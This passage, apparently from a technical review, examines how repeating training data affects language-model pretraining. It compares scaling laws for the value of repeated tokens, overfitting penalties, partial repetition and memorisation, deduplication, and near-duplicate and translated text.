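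The second epoch kept nearly all its value even when the model had as many parameters as there were tokens. The value over four epochs fell as the amount of text per parameter decreased. Chai and Xiong estimated these values from a curve through only two fresh-text runs for each model size, so they also computed ranges for other plausible curve shapes. For the billion-parameter model at four epochs, the range is 0.51 to 0.63.

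### The epoch count at which repeats lose half their value

Chai and Xiong summarise the grid by the number of epochs at which v reaches one half. This half-value epoch count hardly changed with model size, and it grew slowly with the total tokens per parameter:

$$R_{1/2} \approx 2.7\left(\frac{D}{N}\right)^{0.24}$$

The measured epoch counts were four to five at 20 tokens per parameter and about ten at 300. The formula gives 5.5 at 20, which is a little too high because a single power law doesn't capture how little the measured counts change among the smallest budgets.

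The count rises with the budget because the extra loss from repeating text shrinks faster than the benefit of fresh text. If the tokens per parameter double and the number of epochs stays the same, the extra loss roughly halves, while the improvement available from fresh text falls by only about 12%. Repeated text therefore keeps a larger share of the value of fresh text.

Komatsuzaki's old result fits this pattern. The run on fresh data took 20,000 steps, or about 138 million tokens, to match the ten-epoch run. Subtracting the 45 million unique tokens and dividing by the 405 million repeated ones gives a v of about 0.23. The reported 1.8-times speed-up over the first five epochs gives about 0.44. That model ended with about ten tokens per parameter, and at that budget the formula puts the half-value count between four and five epochs. These figures are rough because they compare points along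 the same runs instead of separate runs that each finished their training schedule, but they suggest that the advice to use one epoch came from an experiment well past the point where repeats lose most of their value.

The effective-data law gives a very different answer. With R* at 15, v does not fall to one half until about 25 epochs, whatever the budget. Part of the disagreement comes from measuring repetition by its effect on loss, which can be tiny even when repeated tokens have lost much of their value. With the C4 constants, the 0.5% gap in the 8.7-billion-parameter experiment corresponds to a v of about 0.77, and a v of 0.5 would have given a gap of about 1.3%. A developer who cares only about the final loss can reasonably treat four epochs as almost harmless, but one deciding how much to pay for new text should use the lower figure for the value of a repeated token.

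### Why a fitted law can give the opposite trend

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, disagree with Chai and Xiong about the effect of the budget. They trained models with 14 to 600 million parameters on Dolma-3, the text collection used to train the open OLMo 3 models. They fitted the Chinchilla law to their single-epoch runs, then solved it for the v that would reproduce the observed loss of each repeated run. By this method, v falls both as tokens per parameter increase and as models grow.

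They kept the exponential formula for D′ but let R* depend on model size and on unique tokens per parameter. At 20 unique tokens per parameter, their constants give an R* of about 14 for a model with 30 million parameters and about 4 for one with 600 million. A constant R*, as in the original law, fitted their runs about 40% worse. When they extrapolated to larger models, the usual advice to use four epochs held only for models of about three billion parameters with about 20 tokens per parameter. Larger models needed fewer epochs.

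Qin and colleagues count only unique tokens in the budget, whereas Chai and Xiong count all tokens. The two measures are proportional for a fixed number of epochs, so this difference does not resolve the conflict. Chai and Xiong trace the conflict partly to the method, because a fitted law never passes exactly through the measured losses. Where the curve is flat, as it is at large budgets, an error of a few thousandths of a bit per byte becomes a large error in the number of equivalent tokens, as in the example with 25 billion tokens. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their v absorbs any error in the single-epoch fit, which can push v above 1.

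The shape of the law causes a second error. If v must lie between 0 and 1, the law can never predict a higher loss for a repeated run than for a single pass over the same text. In Chai and Xiong's grid, 21 of the 80 repeated runs that could be compared with a single pass did end with a higher loss. When an effective-data law was fitted to all the runs, these cases pushed the exponent on the data term from 0.19 to 1.04, and the law then missed even some single-epoch runs badly. Its typical error was 13%, against 3% for a law that adds a separate penalty for repetition.

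To isolate the effect of the method, Chai and Xiong also calculated v from a fitted law on their own grid. With this method, v no longer rose with budget, but it did not consistently fall either, so the method explains only part of the conflict. The studies also differed in weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero at every step and limits overfitting. Qin and colleagues used tuned values up to 1.6, while Chai and Xiong used none. Overfitting is worst where there is little text per parameter, so weight decay may have preserved the value of repeats at small budgets in Qin and colleagues' runs and flattened or reversed the trend. The measured curves are the better evidence for models without weight decay. With strong weight decay, it is unclear whether larger budgets make repeats more valuable.

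### From small models to large ones

Chai and Xiong measured only held-out loss, not performance on tasks. This is probably a smaller weakness than it sounds for repeated text, because Qin and colleagues found that single-epoch and multi-epoch models with the same held-out loss did about equally well on tests of reading, common sense, mathematics and code. Their models were small, though, and on the harder tests the models rarely produced correct answers, so the researchers could only measure how well they predicted those answers.

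Model size is the larger uncertainty. The biggest model in the Chai and Xiong grid had 361 million parameters, and only the 8.7-billion-parameter experiment tests a much larger one. For four epochs at about 20 tokens per parameter, Chai and Xiong's fitted rule predicts that repetition adds about 0.01 bits per byte to the loss. They regard this as consistent with the small gap that Muennighoff and colleagues found. But if a token covers four to five bytes of text, that gap of 0.5% is only 0.003 or 0.004 bits per byte, about a third of the prediction. The two experiments used different text and training recipes, so model size may not be the reason for the difference. Even so, four to five epochs may be too low an estimate of the half-value count for models with billions of parameters.

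## When do further passes make a language model worse?

Lovelace and colleagues trained a model with 700 million parameters for five epochs on 500 million tokens of web text, and it ended with a perplexity of 18.48. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability that a model gives to the correct next token, so lower is better. A model of the same design trained for ten epochs on the same amount of text used twice the compute and ended with a worse perplexity of 20.44.

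Whether another pass makes a language model worse depends on the size of the model, the amount of unique text and the number of epochs already completed. Studies that seem to contradict one another often differ mainly in which of these factors they held fixed.

### Why discounting repeated tokens cannot produce overfitting

The effective-data law can't predict that repeating text will give a higher loss than one pass over it, because the effective data D′ never fall below U. But in Chai and Xiong's grid, every run of 16 epochs with at most 20 total tokens per parameter ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text, by as much as 3.21 bits per byte. For comparison, their smallest model reached a loss of 1.28 after one pass over five fresh tokens per parameter.

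Muennighoff and colleagues tried a version of their law that lets the loss rise by having repetition weaken the exponents of the Chinchilla law, but it greatly underestimated how quickly repeats lose their value. They kept the original form, since a developer can stop training before the loss rises. But training programs usually lower the learning rate gradually towards the planned end of the run, which complicates stopping early. Chai and Xiong found that losses measured partway through can rank two training plans in the wrong order. A developer therefore needs a good estimate of the best epoch count before training starts.

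### A separate penalty for repetition

Lovelace and colleagues trained models with 15 million to one billion parameters on 50 million to six billion unique tokens of FineWeb, a filtered collection of web text, for up to 16 epochs. They fitted the Chinchilla law to the single-epoch runs and used it to predict the loss of the other runs as if every repeated token were fresh. They measured the harm from repetition as the difference between the observed and predicted loss. This harm grew faster than the number of repeats, and it was larger for bigger models and smaller datasets.

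Their simplest law adds one term to the Chinchilla law, with a single new constant P:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + P\,(R-1)\,\frac{N}{U}$$

Repeated tokens now have two effects. They count in full towards D, which lowers the third term, and they also raise the last term. For a single epoch, R − 1 is zero and the Chinchilla law returns unchanged. A more detailed version replaces the last term with one that has four constants:

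$$P\,(R-1)^{a}\left(\frac{N}{U^{b}}\right)^{c}$$

On the FineWeb runs, a was about 1.68, b about 0.64 and c about 1.35. Doubling the number of repeats therefore multiplies the penalty by 3.2, doubling the model size multiplies it by 2.5, and doubling the unique text multiplies it by 0.55.

With these constants, the law gives the following losses, in nats per token, for a model with 250 million parameters trained on 200 million unique tokens. The law's first two terms add 2.49 to every row.

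| Epochs | Data term | Penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.71 |
| 12 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.77 |
| 16 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.91 |

The loss is lowest at about eight epochs. It is higher at sixteen epochs than at four, but still much lower than at one. The one-constant version gives a 50% higher penalty at eight epochs, 0.20, but its minimum is at nearly the same point.

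Lovelace and colleagues compared these laws with the effective-data law on their own runs and on 158 of Muennighoff and colleagues' runs, which trained for up to 64 epochs. They refitted every law to each set of runs. The table shows how much of the variation in loss each law explains among the runs that repeated data.

| Law | Constants for repetition | FineWeb runs | Muennighoff and colleagues' runs |
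|---|---|---|---|
| Effective data | 1 | 58% | 84% |
| Effective data and parameters | 2 | 58% | 87% |
| Penalty, simple form | 1 | 95% | 94% |
| Penalty, detailed form | 4 | 99% | 96% |

The simple penalty has no more free parameters than the effective-data law, so its better fit comes from its shape. The second set of runs is the harder test because the researchers had not used those runs to develop the formula.

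*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) also objects that the effective-data law leaves out overfitting, and it models the training loss and the gap between training and test loss as separate curves that move in opposite directions. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, criticise the Chinchilla law for putting model size and data in separate terms that do not interact. Their alternative, SoftQ, lets them interact and fits runs on repeated data substantially better. The penalty of Lovelace and colleagues also links model size and data, through the ratio N/U.

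### The variable z

Chai and Xiong arrived at almost the same term without relying on a fitted law for fresh text. They made a compute-matched comparison for every repeated run and call the difference in loss the excess loss. Across 113 runs with a measurable difference, it followed

$$\text{excess loss} \approx 0.0203\, z^{1.07} \text{ bits per byte}, \qquad z = (R-1)\,\frac{N}{U}$$

The variable z is the number of extra epochs divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter. The parameter count, N, includes the embeddings, the table that stores a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. With the embeddings counted, the formula needed no further correction for model size.

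For a model with 0.3 billion parameters trained for four epochs on three billion unique tokens, z is 3 × 0.3/3 = 0.3, and the excess loss is about 0.006 bits per byte. With half a billion unique tokens, z is 3 × 0.3/0.5 = 1.8, and the excess loss is about 0.038, almost seven times as much. By comparison, a second pass over a billion tokens lowered the loss of one model with about 250 million parameters by 0.048.

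For a developer with no other text, a further pass makes the model worse only when it raises the excess loss by more than the same number of fresh tokens would have lowered the loss. Such a developer may therefore have been right to continue training even if the model has an excess loss.

The penalty for repeating data has a similar form across studies, but its size varies widely. At z = 1, Chai and Xiong's formula gives 0.0203 bits per byte, or about 0.06 to 0.07 nats per token if a token covers four to five bytes. The constant P in Lovelace and colleagues' simple law is 0.023 nats on their own runs and 0.003 on those of Muennighoff and colleagues, so the largest estimate is about twenty times the smallest. On the Muennighoff runs, the detailed law also gave an exponent of 1.04 on the number of repeats instead of 1.68, so the damage hardly accelerated as repeats increased.

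Muennighoff and colleagues trained models with 146 million parameters on 100 million tokens and found the lowest loss at 59 epochs, whereas the constants from the FineWeb runs would put the minimum at nine or ten. Some of their models trained on the same tokens also showed epoch-wise double descent, with the rise at 200 epochs, which neither penalty formula can reproduce.

The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, does not seem to explain the gap. Chai and Xiong trained a 59-million-parameter model with Muon, the optimiser they used throughout, and with the more common AdamW. Going from one epoch to 32 at the same total number of tokens raised the loss from 1.11 to 1.87 with Muon and from 1.15 to 1.76 with AdamW. Regularisation probably explains part of the gap, since Chai and Xiong used no weight decay and Lovelace and colleagues found that strong weight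 decay makes P much smaller. A developer can reasonably reuse the formula for z, but has to fit the constant to their own training recipe.

### Why studies disagree about model size

Some experiments suggest that large models tolerate less repetition than small ones, and others suggest that size hardly matters or even that repetition harms large models less. Chai and Xiong obtained all three results by changing what they held fixed as the model grew.

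In the first experiment, every model trained on the same billion tokens of web text. Loss was lowest after 15.3 epochs for a model with 127 million parameters, 7.9 at 252 million, 5.8 at 511 million, 4.1 at one billion and 3.6 at two billion. Models with 59 million parameters or fewer showed no clear rise in loss even after 64 epochs. The largest models gained most from the second pass, which lowered the loss by 0.065 bits per byte at two billion parameters and by 0.031 at 14 million. But after 32 epochs, the two-billion-parameter model's loss was 0.50 higher than after a single pass, while the 59-million-parameter model's was still 0.09 lower.

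They then scaled the amount of text with model size, at 2.5 unique tokens per parameter. The best number of epochs on web text stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 for models from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

A final experiment fixed the total training tokens at 20 per parameter and took half of them from a subset that the model trained on eight times. Compared with training only on fresh text, this raised the loss of a 45-million-parameter model by 0.032 bits per byte and that of a 1.2-billion-parameter model by 0.022.

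| Held fixed as the model grows | Change in z | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|
| Unique tokens (U) | rises in proportion to N | best epoch count falls from about 15 to about 4 |
| Unique tokens per parameter (U/N) | falls slightly | best epoch count stays near 4 on web text |
| Total tokens per parameter (D/N) | falls slightly | repetition costs larger models less |

The slight fall in z occurs because Chai and Xiong set the amount of text in proportion to the parameters outside the embedding table, and that table is a smaller share of a larger model. The full parameter count is 1.71 times the count without embeddings at 45 million parameters, and 1.08 times at 1.2 billion.

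A developer who finds the best epoch count with a small pilot model can use it for a larger model only if the amount of unique text also grows. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) offers theoretical support by proving that, in linear regression, the number of passes worth making grows with the size of the dataset.

The Galactica models also fit this pattern. All sizes trained on the same 106 billion tokens, and only the largest began to overfit. Its z was about 3.7 by the end of training. Muennighoff and colleagues doubt that the harm was lasting. Their 8.7-billion-parameter models also showed small jumps in held-out loss at the start of a new epoch, but these soon faded, so they suspect that the largest Galactica model could have benefited from more training.

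### Hundreds of passes over a small collection

An earlier study, *To Repeat or Not To Repeat* (Xue, Fu and colleagues, 2023), also kept the text fixed and found strong overfitting in large models. It used three sizes of T5, a Google model that learns by filling in hidden stretches of text. Each run processed about 34 billion tokens of C4, either all seen once, 537 million seen 64 times, or 134 million seen 256 times.

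The largest model, with about 2.8 billion parameters, used more compute but did worse on the smallest collection than a model with 784 million parameters did on the collection four times as large. Their z values are about 5,300 and 90, so z correctly predicts which model is harmed more, but it can't predict by how much. The highest z in Chai and Xiong's grid was about 100, and at 5,300 their formula would give an excess loss of nearly 200 bits per byte, whereas guessing bytes at random gives a loss of only eight.

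The damage to the smallest T5 model was modest. After 256 passes over 134 million tokens, it filled in 61.7% of the hidden tokens correctly, against 64.6% for the single-pass model. Xue and colleagues then trained both models further to answer questions about short passages. The repeated-data model scored 88.1 for overlap with the correct answers, against 90.0 for the single-pass model. T5's training task may soften the effect of repetition, because different words can be hidden each time a passage is repeated. However, with UL2, a more varied mixture of training tasks, repetition lowered the question-answering score slightly more, by 2.5 points instead of 1.9.

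Xue and colleagues also tested whether large models overfit because they have more parameters or because they do more computation. A model that used each layer twice, and so had half the usual parameters for the same computation, was harmed less by repeated data. A mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks, had twice the parameters for similar computation and was harmed more. Doubling or quadrupling the computation while keeping the parameters constant did not clearly increase the harm.

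The closest match was between an ordinary model with 784 million parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 701 million. The second used 0.39 times as much computation, yet the two overfitted in almost the same pattern. This supports using the number of parameters in z. It also means developers can use a mixture-of-experts model to find out, with less computation, when a large ordinary model will start to overfit.

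### Code wears out sooner than prose

The same value of z can still give different results on different kinds of text. Chai and Xiong trained a 59-million-parameter model separately on seven sources, with 200 million unique tokens of each. Further passes improved the results on every source through four or eight epochs. By 16 epochs, the loss on code from GitHub was 0.16 bits per byte above its minimum, while the loss on books had not risen.

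The rise in loss was larger for sources with low unigram entropy, a measure of how hard it is to guess a token from token frequencies alone. Code scores low because it reuses a small set of tokens. The correlation between entropy and the rise in loss was −0.89 across only seven sources, but a measure based on how well each text compresses put them in the same order. The experiments with 2.5 unique tokens per parameter showed the same pattern. Twelve epochs on web text still beat one at every model size, while on code they were worse than one by 0.16 to 0.25 bits per byte. The best epoch count on code also fell from 3.1 to 2.5 as the models grew. Developers therefore have less room to repeat code, even though it is one of the fields in which text runs short first.

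Better training text does not seem to allow more passes. Galactica's developers suggested that their carefully chosen scientific text had protected their models from overfitting. Xue and colleagues tested this by replacing C4 with the same amount of Wikipedia, and heavy repetition did about as much damage. The exact-match score on the reading questions fell by 3.0 points with Wikipedia and 2.5 with C4. Lovelace and colleagues repeated their experiment on FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb chosen for educational value. The models reached a lower loss at every size, but P was 0.0218, against 0.0231 for ordinary FineWeb. Muennighoff and colleagues found that 59 epochs worked best on their 100 million tokens of C4, with or without stricter removal of duplicates.

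### How to spend extra compute on a fixed collection

A developer with a fixed collection can spend extra compute on a larger model or on more epochs. The studies give three different answers.

Muennighoff and colleagues favour training a smaller model for more epochs. In their fitted law, excess parameters lose value about three times as fast as repeated tokens. To test this, they trained two models on 25 billion unique tokens with equal compute. The model with 27% fewer parameters and correspondingly more epochs reached a lower loss than the one sized by the Chinchilla law. By the same reasoning, Galactica would have had 40 billion parameters and trained for almost 13 epochs, instead of 120 billion and 4.25.

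Lovelace and colleagues favour larger models and fewer epochs, and they attribute the disagreement to the poorly fitting C4 constants in the earlier law. When they refitted those constants to the single-epoch runs in the same study, the constant that controls how slowly extra parameters lose value rose from 5.3 to about 3,300. Extra parameters then lose almost no value, so the refitted law predicts that larger models trained for fewer epochs will do best. The refit does not change the result of the two trained models, in which the smaller one performed better.

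The researchers also trained the model that each law predicts is best for a given collection and compute budget. Each table entry gives the model size, number of epochs and resulting perplexity.

| Unique tokens | Compute (operations) | Chinchilla law, repeats counted as fresh | Effective-data law | Detailed penalty law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 280 million, 12 epochs: 25.31 | 500 million, 7 epochs: 23.91 | 700 million, 5 epochs: 22.90 |
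| 500 million | 1 × 10¹⁹ | 390 million, 8 epochs: 18.95 | 550 million, 6 epochs: 18.65 | 700 million, 5 epochs: 18.48 |
| 500 million | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 700 million, 10 epochs: 20.44 | 950 million, 7 epochs: 19.34 | 2.2 billion, 3 epochs: 17.73 |

The larger model did better each time, by the widest margin where there was the most compute relative to the text. In the last row, the 2.2-billion-parameter model trained for three epochs also had the lowest average loss on 19 language tasks, at 1.34 bits per byte compared with 1.38 for the 700-million-parameter model trained for ten. In the middle row, the differences in perplexity are small enough that the choice of law hardly matters.

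Chai and Xiong find that model size and epochs should grow together, each roughly with the square root of compute, but only up to a limit. Models scaled this way train on 16 to 24 tokens per parameter, counting repeats. Predicted loss is lowest at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs for 500 million unique tokens, and at 297 million parameters and 5.6 epochs for a billion. Both epoch counts are close to the point at which repeated tokens lose half their value. Below the limit, the exact split between model size and epochs matters little, and choosing the model size as if repeated tokens were fresh raises loss by at most 0.002 bits per byte.

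Much of the dispute arises because the studies worked on different sides of this limit. For 500 million tokens, the limit is 2.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, and Lovelace and colleagues used four to eight times as much compute. Their 2.2-billion-parameter model trained on about 0.7 tokens per parameter, while the minimum in Chai and Xiong's grid was five. Chai and Xiong accept that any further gains past the limit would have to come from models with so few tokens per parameter. Muennighoff and colleagues' 25-billion-token comparison used models with about 20 tokens per parameter or more, where Chai and Xiong's results suggest that a moderate change in size makes little difference.

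Larger models can also get worse when given more compute. When Lovelace and colleagues raised the compute for 500 million tokens from 2 × 10¹⁹ to 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, they followed their law and trained a five-billion-parameter model for two epochs, and the perplexity rose from 17.73 to 18.16. With 250 million tokens and 10¹⁹ operations, they again followed the law and trained a three-billion-parameter model for two epochs. Its perplexity was 23.13, slightly worse than the 22.90 they had reached with half the compute. These runs used ordinary weight decay. With stronger weight decay, the models benefited from the larger budgets.

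## What happens when only a small part of the data is repeated?

Developers seldom repeat a whole training set evenly. Some texts appear many times, because a developer values them or a web crawl collected many copies, and the rest appear once. Laws fitted to whole-set repetition are of little use for predicting the effects of this uneven repetition.

### A tenth of the tokens from a small pool

In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) isolated this case by training every model on 100 billion tokens of web text and books. In the main runs, 90 billion tokens were unique and the other 10 billion came from a small pool, drawn at random from the same source. They kept the 10% share fixed and varied the pool's size, so a pool of one billion tokens appeared ten times, one of 100 million appeared 100 times, and one of ten million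 appeared 1,000 times. They measured loss on held-out text that contained nothing from the pool.

A few repeats did little harm. For a model with 800 million parameters, the harm peaked at about 100 repeats, when the pool of repeated text was 0.1% of the size of the run. The model's loss was then nearly as high as that of a model with 340 million parameters, although nine-tenths of its training text was unique.

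The damage shrank again at higher repeat counts, and the most harmful count depended on model size. With 122 repeats, models below 100 million parameters were almost unharmed, and the harm was greatest for models of about a billion. With 1,220 repeats, models of 10 to 100 million parameters performed like models 0.55 times their size, while a billion-parameter model performed like one 0.8 times its size. Runs that took 90% of their tokens from the repeated pool also showed epoch-wise double descent.

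The peak occurred when training loss on the pool approached zero. A developer can therefore track the loss on repeated text separately and treat a sharp drop towards zero as a warning.

### What memorising the pool costs

Hernandez and colleagues use rough arithmetic to explain why a small pool can do so much damage. A model with 800 million parameters has a loss of about 2.0 nats per token, one with 400 million has about 2.2, and memorised text has a loss of zero. If the pool makes up 10% of the training tokens, and the larger model memorises it but predicts everything else as badly as the smaller one, its average training loss is 0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98. That is slightly below 2.0, so training can favour memorising the pool even though the model gets worse at all unfamiliar text.

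The same arithmetic suggests a milder effect when less of the run is repeated. If the pool supplies 3% of the tokens, the exchange is worthwhile only while the loss on other text stays below about 2.06, which is roughly the loss of a model 1.2 times smaller. The measured effect at 3% was equivalent to making the model at most 1.15 times smaller.

This also suggests why the middle counts are worst. A model can't memorise a large pool that it sees only a few times, and memorising a tiny pool that it sees thousands of times takes up little of its capacity. In between, the pool is small enough to memorise but large enough that memorising it displaces other things the model would have learned.

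Repeating a small part of the data can damage a model's ability to copy. Hernandez and colleagues tested this by measuring loss on 11 consecutive copies of the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel. A model that copies well should predict the later copies easily. When 3% of training tokens were repeated the most damaging number of times, some models copied only as well as models a third of their size. Where the damage was greatest, a small two-layer model gained nothing from seeing more copies of the paragraph.

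The researchers linked this to induction heads. An attention head is a component that lets a language model use earlier tokens to predict the next one. An induction head looks for an earlier place where the current token appeared and raises the probability of whatever came next there. The researchers scored how reliably heads found the right place in repeated strings of random tokens. With 3% of tokens repeated, the average score matched that of a model about a third smaller. A one-layer model, which is too shallow for induction heads, also lost a simpler form of copying. In the last three appearances of "Potters", a model trained on unique text gave "ters" a probability above 97% after "Pot", while one trained with repeats gave it less than 4%.

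The damage partly wears off with further training. A model that took 90% of its tokens from the repeated pool, at the most harmful number of repeats, performed like one 73 times smaller. After fine-tuning on Python code, it still did worse than a model trained on the code from scratch, but the gap was equivalent to making the model only 1.6 times smaller.

### The same test with budgets scaled to the model

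Hernandez and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens. That is 10,000 tokens per parameter for a ten-million-parameter model and 100 for a billion-parameter model, which is still five times the Chinchilla ratio. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with token budgets that grew with model size. They trained models of six sizes, from 34 to 344 million parameters, on deduplicated educational web text. The standard budget was 20 tokens per parameter, and for most sizes they also tried budgets from a quarter to four times that size. They again took a tenth of the tokens from the pool, shuffled the copies among the other documents, and used repeat counts of up to 20,000.

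Held-out loss again peaked at a middle count. The peak was 1.0% to 4.2% above the loss of a run without repeats, with a median of 3.1%. Recovery at the highest counts was often incomplete. The worst count was about 1,400 for the smallest model and about 155 for the largest, and followed

$$R_{\text{peak}} \approx 2.31 \times 10^{10}\, N^{-0.96}$$

Doubling the model size thus roughly halves the worst count. At 800 million parameters the formula gives about 66, not far from the roughly 100 that Hernandez and colleagues found with a very different budget. The formula can't hold for much larger models, because at about 60 billion parameters it gives a worst count of one, which means no repetition.

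A rise of 3% in loss sounds small, so Chudnovsky and colleagues converted it into compute. They fitted a curve to the six runs without repeats at the standard budget:

$$L(C) = 2.365 + 6.647 \times 10^{5}\, C^{-0.317}$$

Here C is the training compute in arithmetic operations. For the 344-million-parameter model, the curve gives a loss of 2.93 nats at full compute and 3.01 at 67% of it. The curve is so flat that the 0.08-nat rise in loss at the worst repeat count is equivalent to cutting compute by a third. The equivalent cut was 19% for the two smallest models and grew with model size.

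If the repeated tokens had merely been useless, the run should have done about as well as one with 90% of the compute. The extra loss shows that the repeats harmed what the model learned from the other text. The 67% figure is uncertain because the curve behind it has three constants, is based on only six runs and misses some of them by up to 0.015 nats, an error that would move the figure by about five points. Each setting was also run only once, so the evidence that a peak exists is stronger than the evidence for its height.

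### A regression with duplicated rows

Chudnovsky and colleagues show that the peak can occur without a neural network, in ordinary least squares regression. In their example, each row of data has p random inputs, and the label is an exact weighted sum of all of them. The model can use only the first m inputs, so the contribution of the others looks like noise. It is fitted to n different rows, plus d further rows that each appear r times.

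Noise from different rows tends to cancel. Copies of one row all carry the same noise, so it adds up. Write C_u and C_d for the matrices that summarise the visible inputs of the n unique rows and of one copy of the d repeated rows. Let G = C_u + rC_d, which measures how much weight the rows carry in the fit, and H = C_u + r²C_d, which measures how much noise they bring in. The expected error on new data is then

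$$\lVert\beta_{\text{out}}\rVert^2\left[1+\operatorname{tr}\left(G^{-2}H\right)\right]$$

The factor in front is the error from the hidden inputs, which no fit can remove. Repeating a row r times multiplies its weight in the fit by r and its contribution to the noise term by r².

Suppose the model can use 100 inputs and has 9,000 different rows, plus 1,000 more rows filled with repeats. The formula gives roughly these results, compared with a fit to 10,000 different rows.

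| Copies of each repeated row | Different rows repeated | Rise in error on new data |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 100 | 0.8% |
| 100 | 10 | 2.7% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.0% |

With ten copies, a repeated row has too little weight against the 9,000 others to change the fit much. With 100 copies, it has about as much weight as the others combined in the one direction it affects, so the fit moves well towards the row's noise, and ten such rows distort ten of the 100 directions. With 1,000 copies, the fit reproduces the row almost exactly, but the single repeated row distorts only one direction. In the researchers' simulations, the most harmful number of different repeated rows grew with the number of inputs the model could use. Similarly, larger language models did worst with larger pools.

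This supports the idea that memorising a middle-sized pool uses up capacity, but the language model results fit it imperfectly. In the regression, the most harmful pool size depends little on the number of other rows. In the language models, the most harmful repeat count hardly changed with the length of the run. Since a tenth of the tokens always came from the pool, the most harmful pool was about four times as large in a run four times as long. If a fixed capacity for memorising determined the peak, the most harmful pool size would have stayed the same and the repeat count would have risen. Something besides capacity probably affects where the peak falls, perhaps how often a model must see a text to memorise it.

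### Why a few repeats of a larger subset cost less

In some runs, Chai and Xiong used a milder form of partial repetition, drawing half of the training tokens from a repeated subset. Across model sizes, and on both web text and code, showing each text in the subset eight times increased loss by 0.022 to 0.034 bits per byte. Showing each text twice increased it by at most 0.004.

These results are compatible with the peaks at higher counts. The worst result for the 344-million-parameter model is also a rise of about 0.02 to 0.03 bits per byte, assuming a token covers four to five bytes. Chudnovsky and colleagues' result sounds more severe mainly because they express it as lost compute. The peak is striking because the repeated text made up only a tenth of the run, whereas Chai and Xiong had to repeat half of the run to cause similar harm.

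The two experiments also cover different parts of the curve. Chai and Xiong's subset at eight repeats held 1.25 tokens per parameter, while the most harmful pool for the 344-million-parameter model held about 0.013. In a separate study of 45-million-parameter models, Chai and Xiong varied the share f of tokens taken from the subset and the number of times R_sub each text in it appeared, up to 32. The extra loss was proportional to

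$$f^{1.63}\, z_{\text{sub}}^{0.53}$$

where z_sub is the same measure as z for whole-set repetition, calculated from the subset alone. This formula only rises. If it held for 155 repeats of a tenth of the tokens, the cost would be about 0.1 bits per byte, roughly four times what Chudnovsky and colleagues measured. The cost must therefore level off and eventually fall, as it did in their runs.

In the range Chai and Xiong tested, spreading repeats over more text worked better. They compared a schedule that took half its tokens from a subset seen twice with one that took a third from a subset seen four times. Both had the same number of distinct tokens and the same number of extra exposures. The more concentrated schedule was worse by 0.004 bits per byte on average, and worse in all 18 paired comparisons. None of their partial schedules measurably beat fresh text.

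In practice, developers choose which text to repeat rather than repeating a random sample. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports runs in which a fixed share of the tokens came from one specialised field. New text always gave a lower loss than repeats, but the size of the difference depended on the text. Four passes over mathematics raised the loss only slightly compared with new text. Two passes over Wikipedia text were nearly as good as new text, but more than two were much worse. Developers therefore need a separate limit on repetition for each collection.

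### Copies that nobody meant to include

Many repeats enter training sets by accident. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, searched four standard text collections for repeats in two ways. One program removed any passage of at least 50 tokens that occurred word for word somewhere else. A second program compared whole documents by their overlapping five-token sequences, which also catches pages that differ only in a place name or a date. The second program identified 3% of the documents in C4 and nearly 14% of those in RealNews, a collection of news articles, as near-copies. C4 still contained 61,036 copies of one 61-word passage of advertising text, although its creators had already tried to remove duplicates.

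The researchers trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the original C4 and on smaller versions with repeated text removed. The models trained on the smaller versions predicted unfamiliar text about as well or better, and they copied far less. After one epoch, 1.9% of the tokens that the original model generated without a prompt were in passages of 50 or more tokens copied word for word from its training text. For the models trained on the smaller versions, the share was between 0.1% and 0.2%.

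In C4, 1.8 million groups of these accidental near-copies were pairs, but 280 groups had more than 5,000 members and one had 250,933. Pairs probably do little harm, judging by Chai and Xiong's results for a subset seen twice. The very large groups contain little distinct text to memorise. Groups between these sizes are more likely to use up model capacity. The number of repeats that does the most harm falls as models grow, so smaller groups should do more harm in larger models.

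Duplicates also distort the measurement of held-out loss. Lee and colleagues found that 4.6% of validation documents in C4 and 14.4% in RealNews had a near-copy in the training set. Transformer-XL, an earlier language model, had a perplexity of 10.1 on test sentences with near-copies in its training data and 23.6 on the others. Cleaning the training data can therefore seem to make a model worse. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, models trained on a more strictly cleaned C4 had a higher loss on ordinary C4 text, which itself contains duplicates.

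Overlap between test and training text distorts measured loss more when the training text is repeated. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) reports loss on clean held-out text and on held-out text that overlapped heavily with a repeated collection. For a model with 35 million parameters, loss on the overlapping text was 0.126 nats lower than on the clean text after one pass over the collection, and 0.553 nats lower after 48 passes. A test set with many such overlaps would make heavy repetition look much better than it is.

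### Texts that mean the same

Programs that find duplicates by comparing wording miss translations and paraphrases. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, argue that these act more like exact copies as models become more capable. They made altered versions of 1,000 documents, including machine translations into Chinese, French and German, and compared the weight updates that the original and altered versions would produce. In weaker models, the updates depended mostly on surface features such as language. In stronger models, a document and its translation changed the weights in more similar directions than two unrelated documents did.

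If ρ is the similarity between the updates from two texts with the same meaning, and n documents are spread evenly over K meanings, the researchers estimate that the documents are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+\rho\,(n-1)/K}$$

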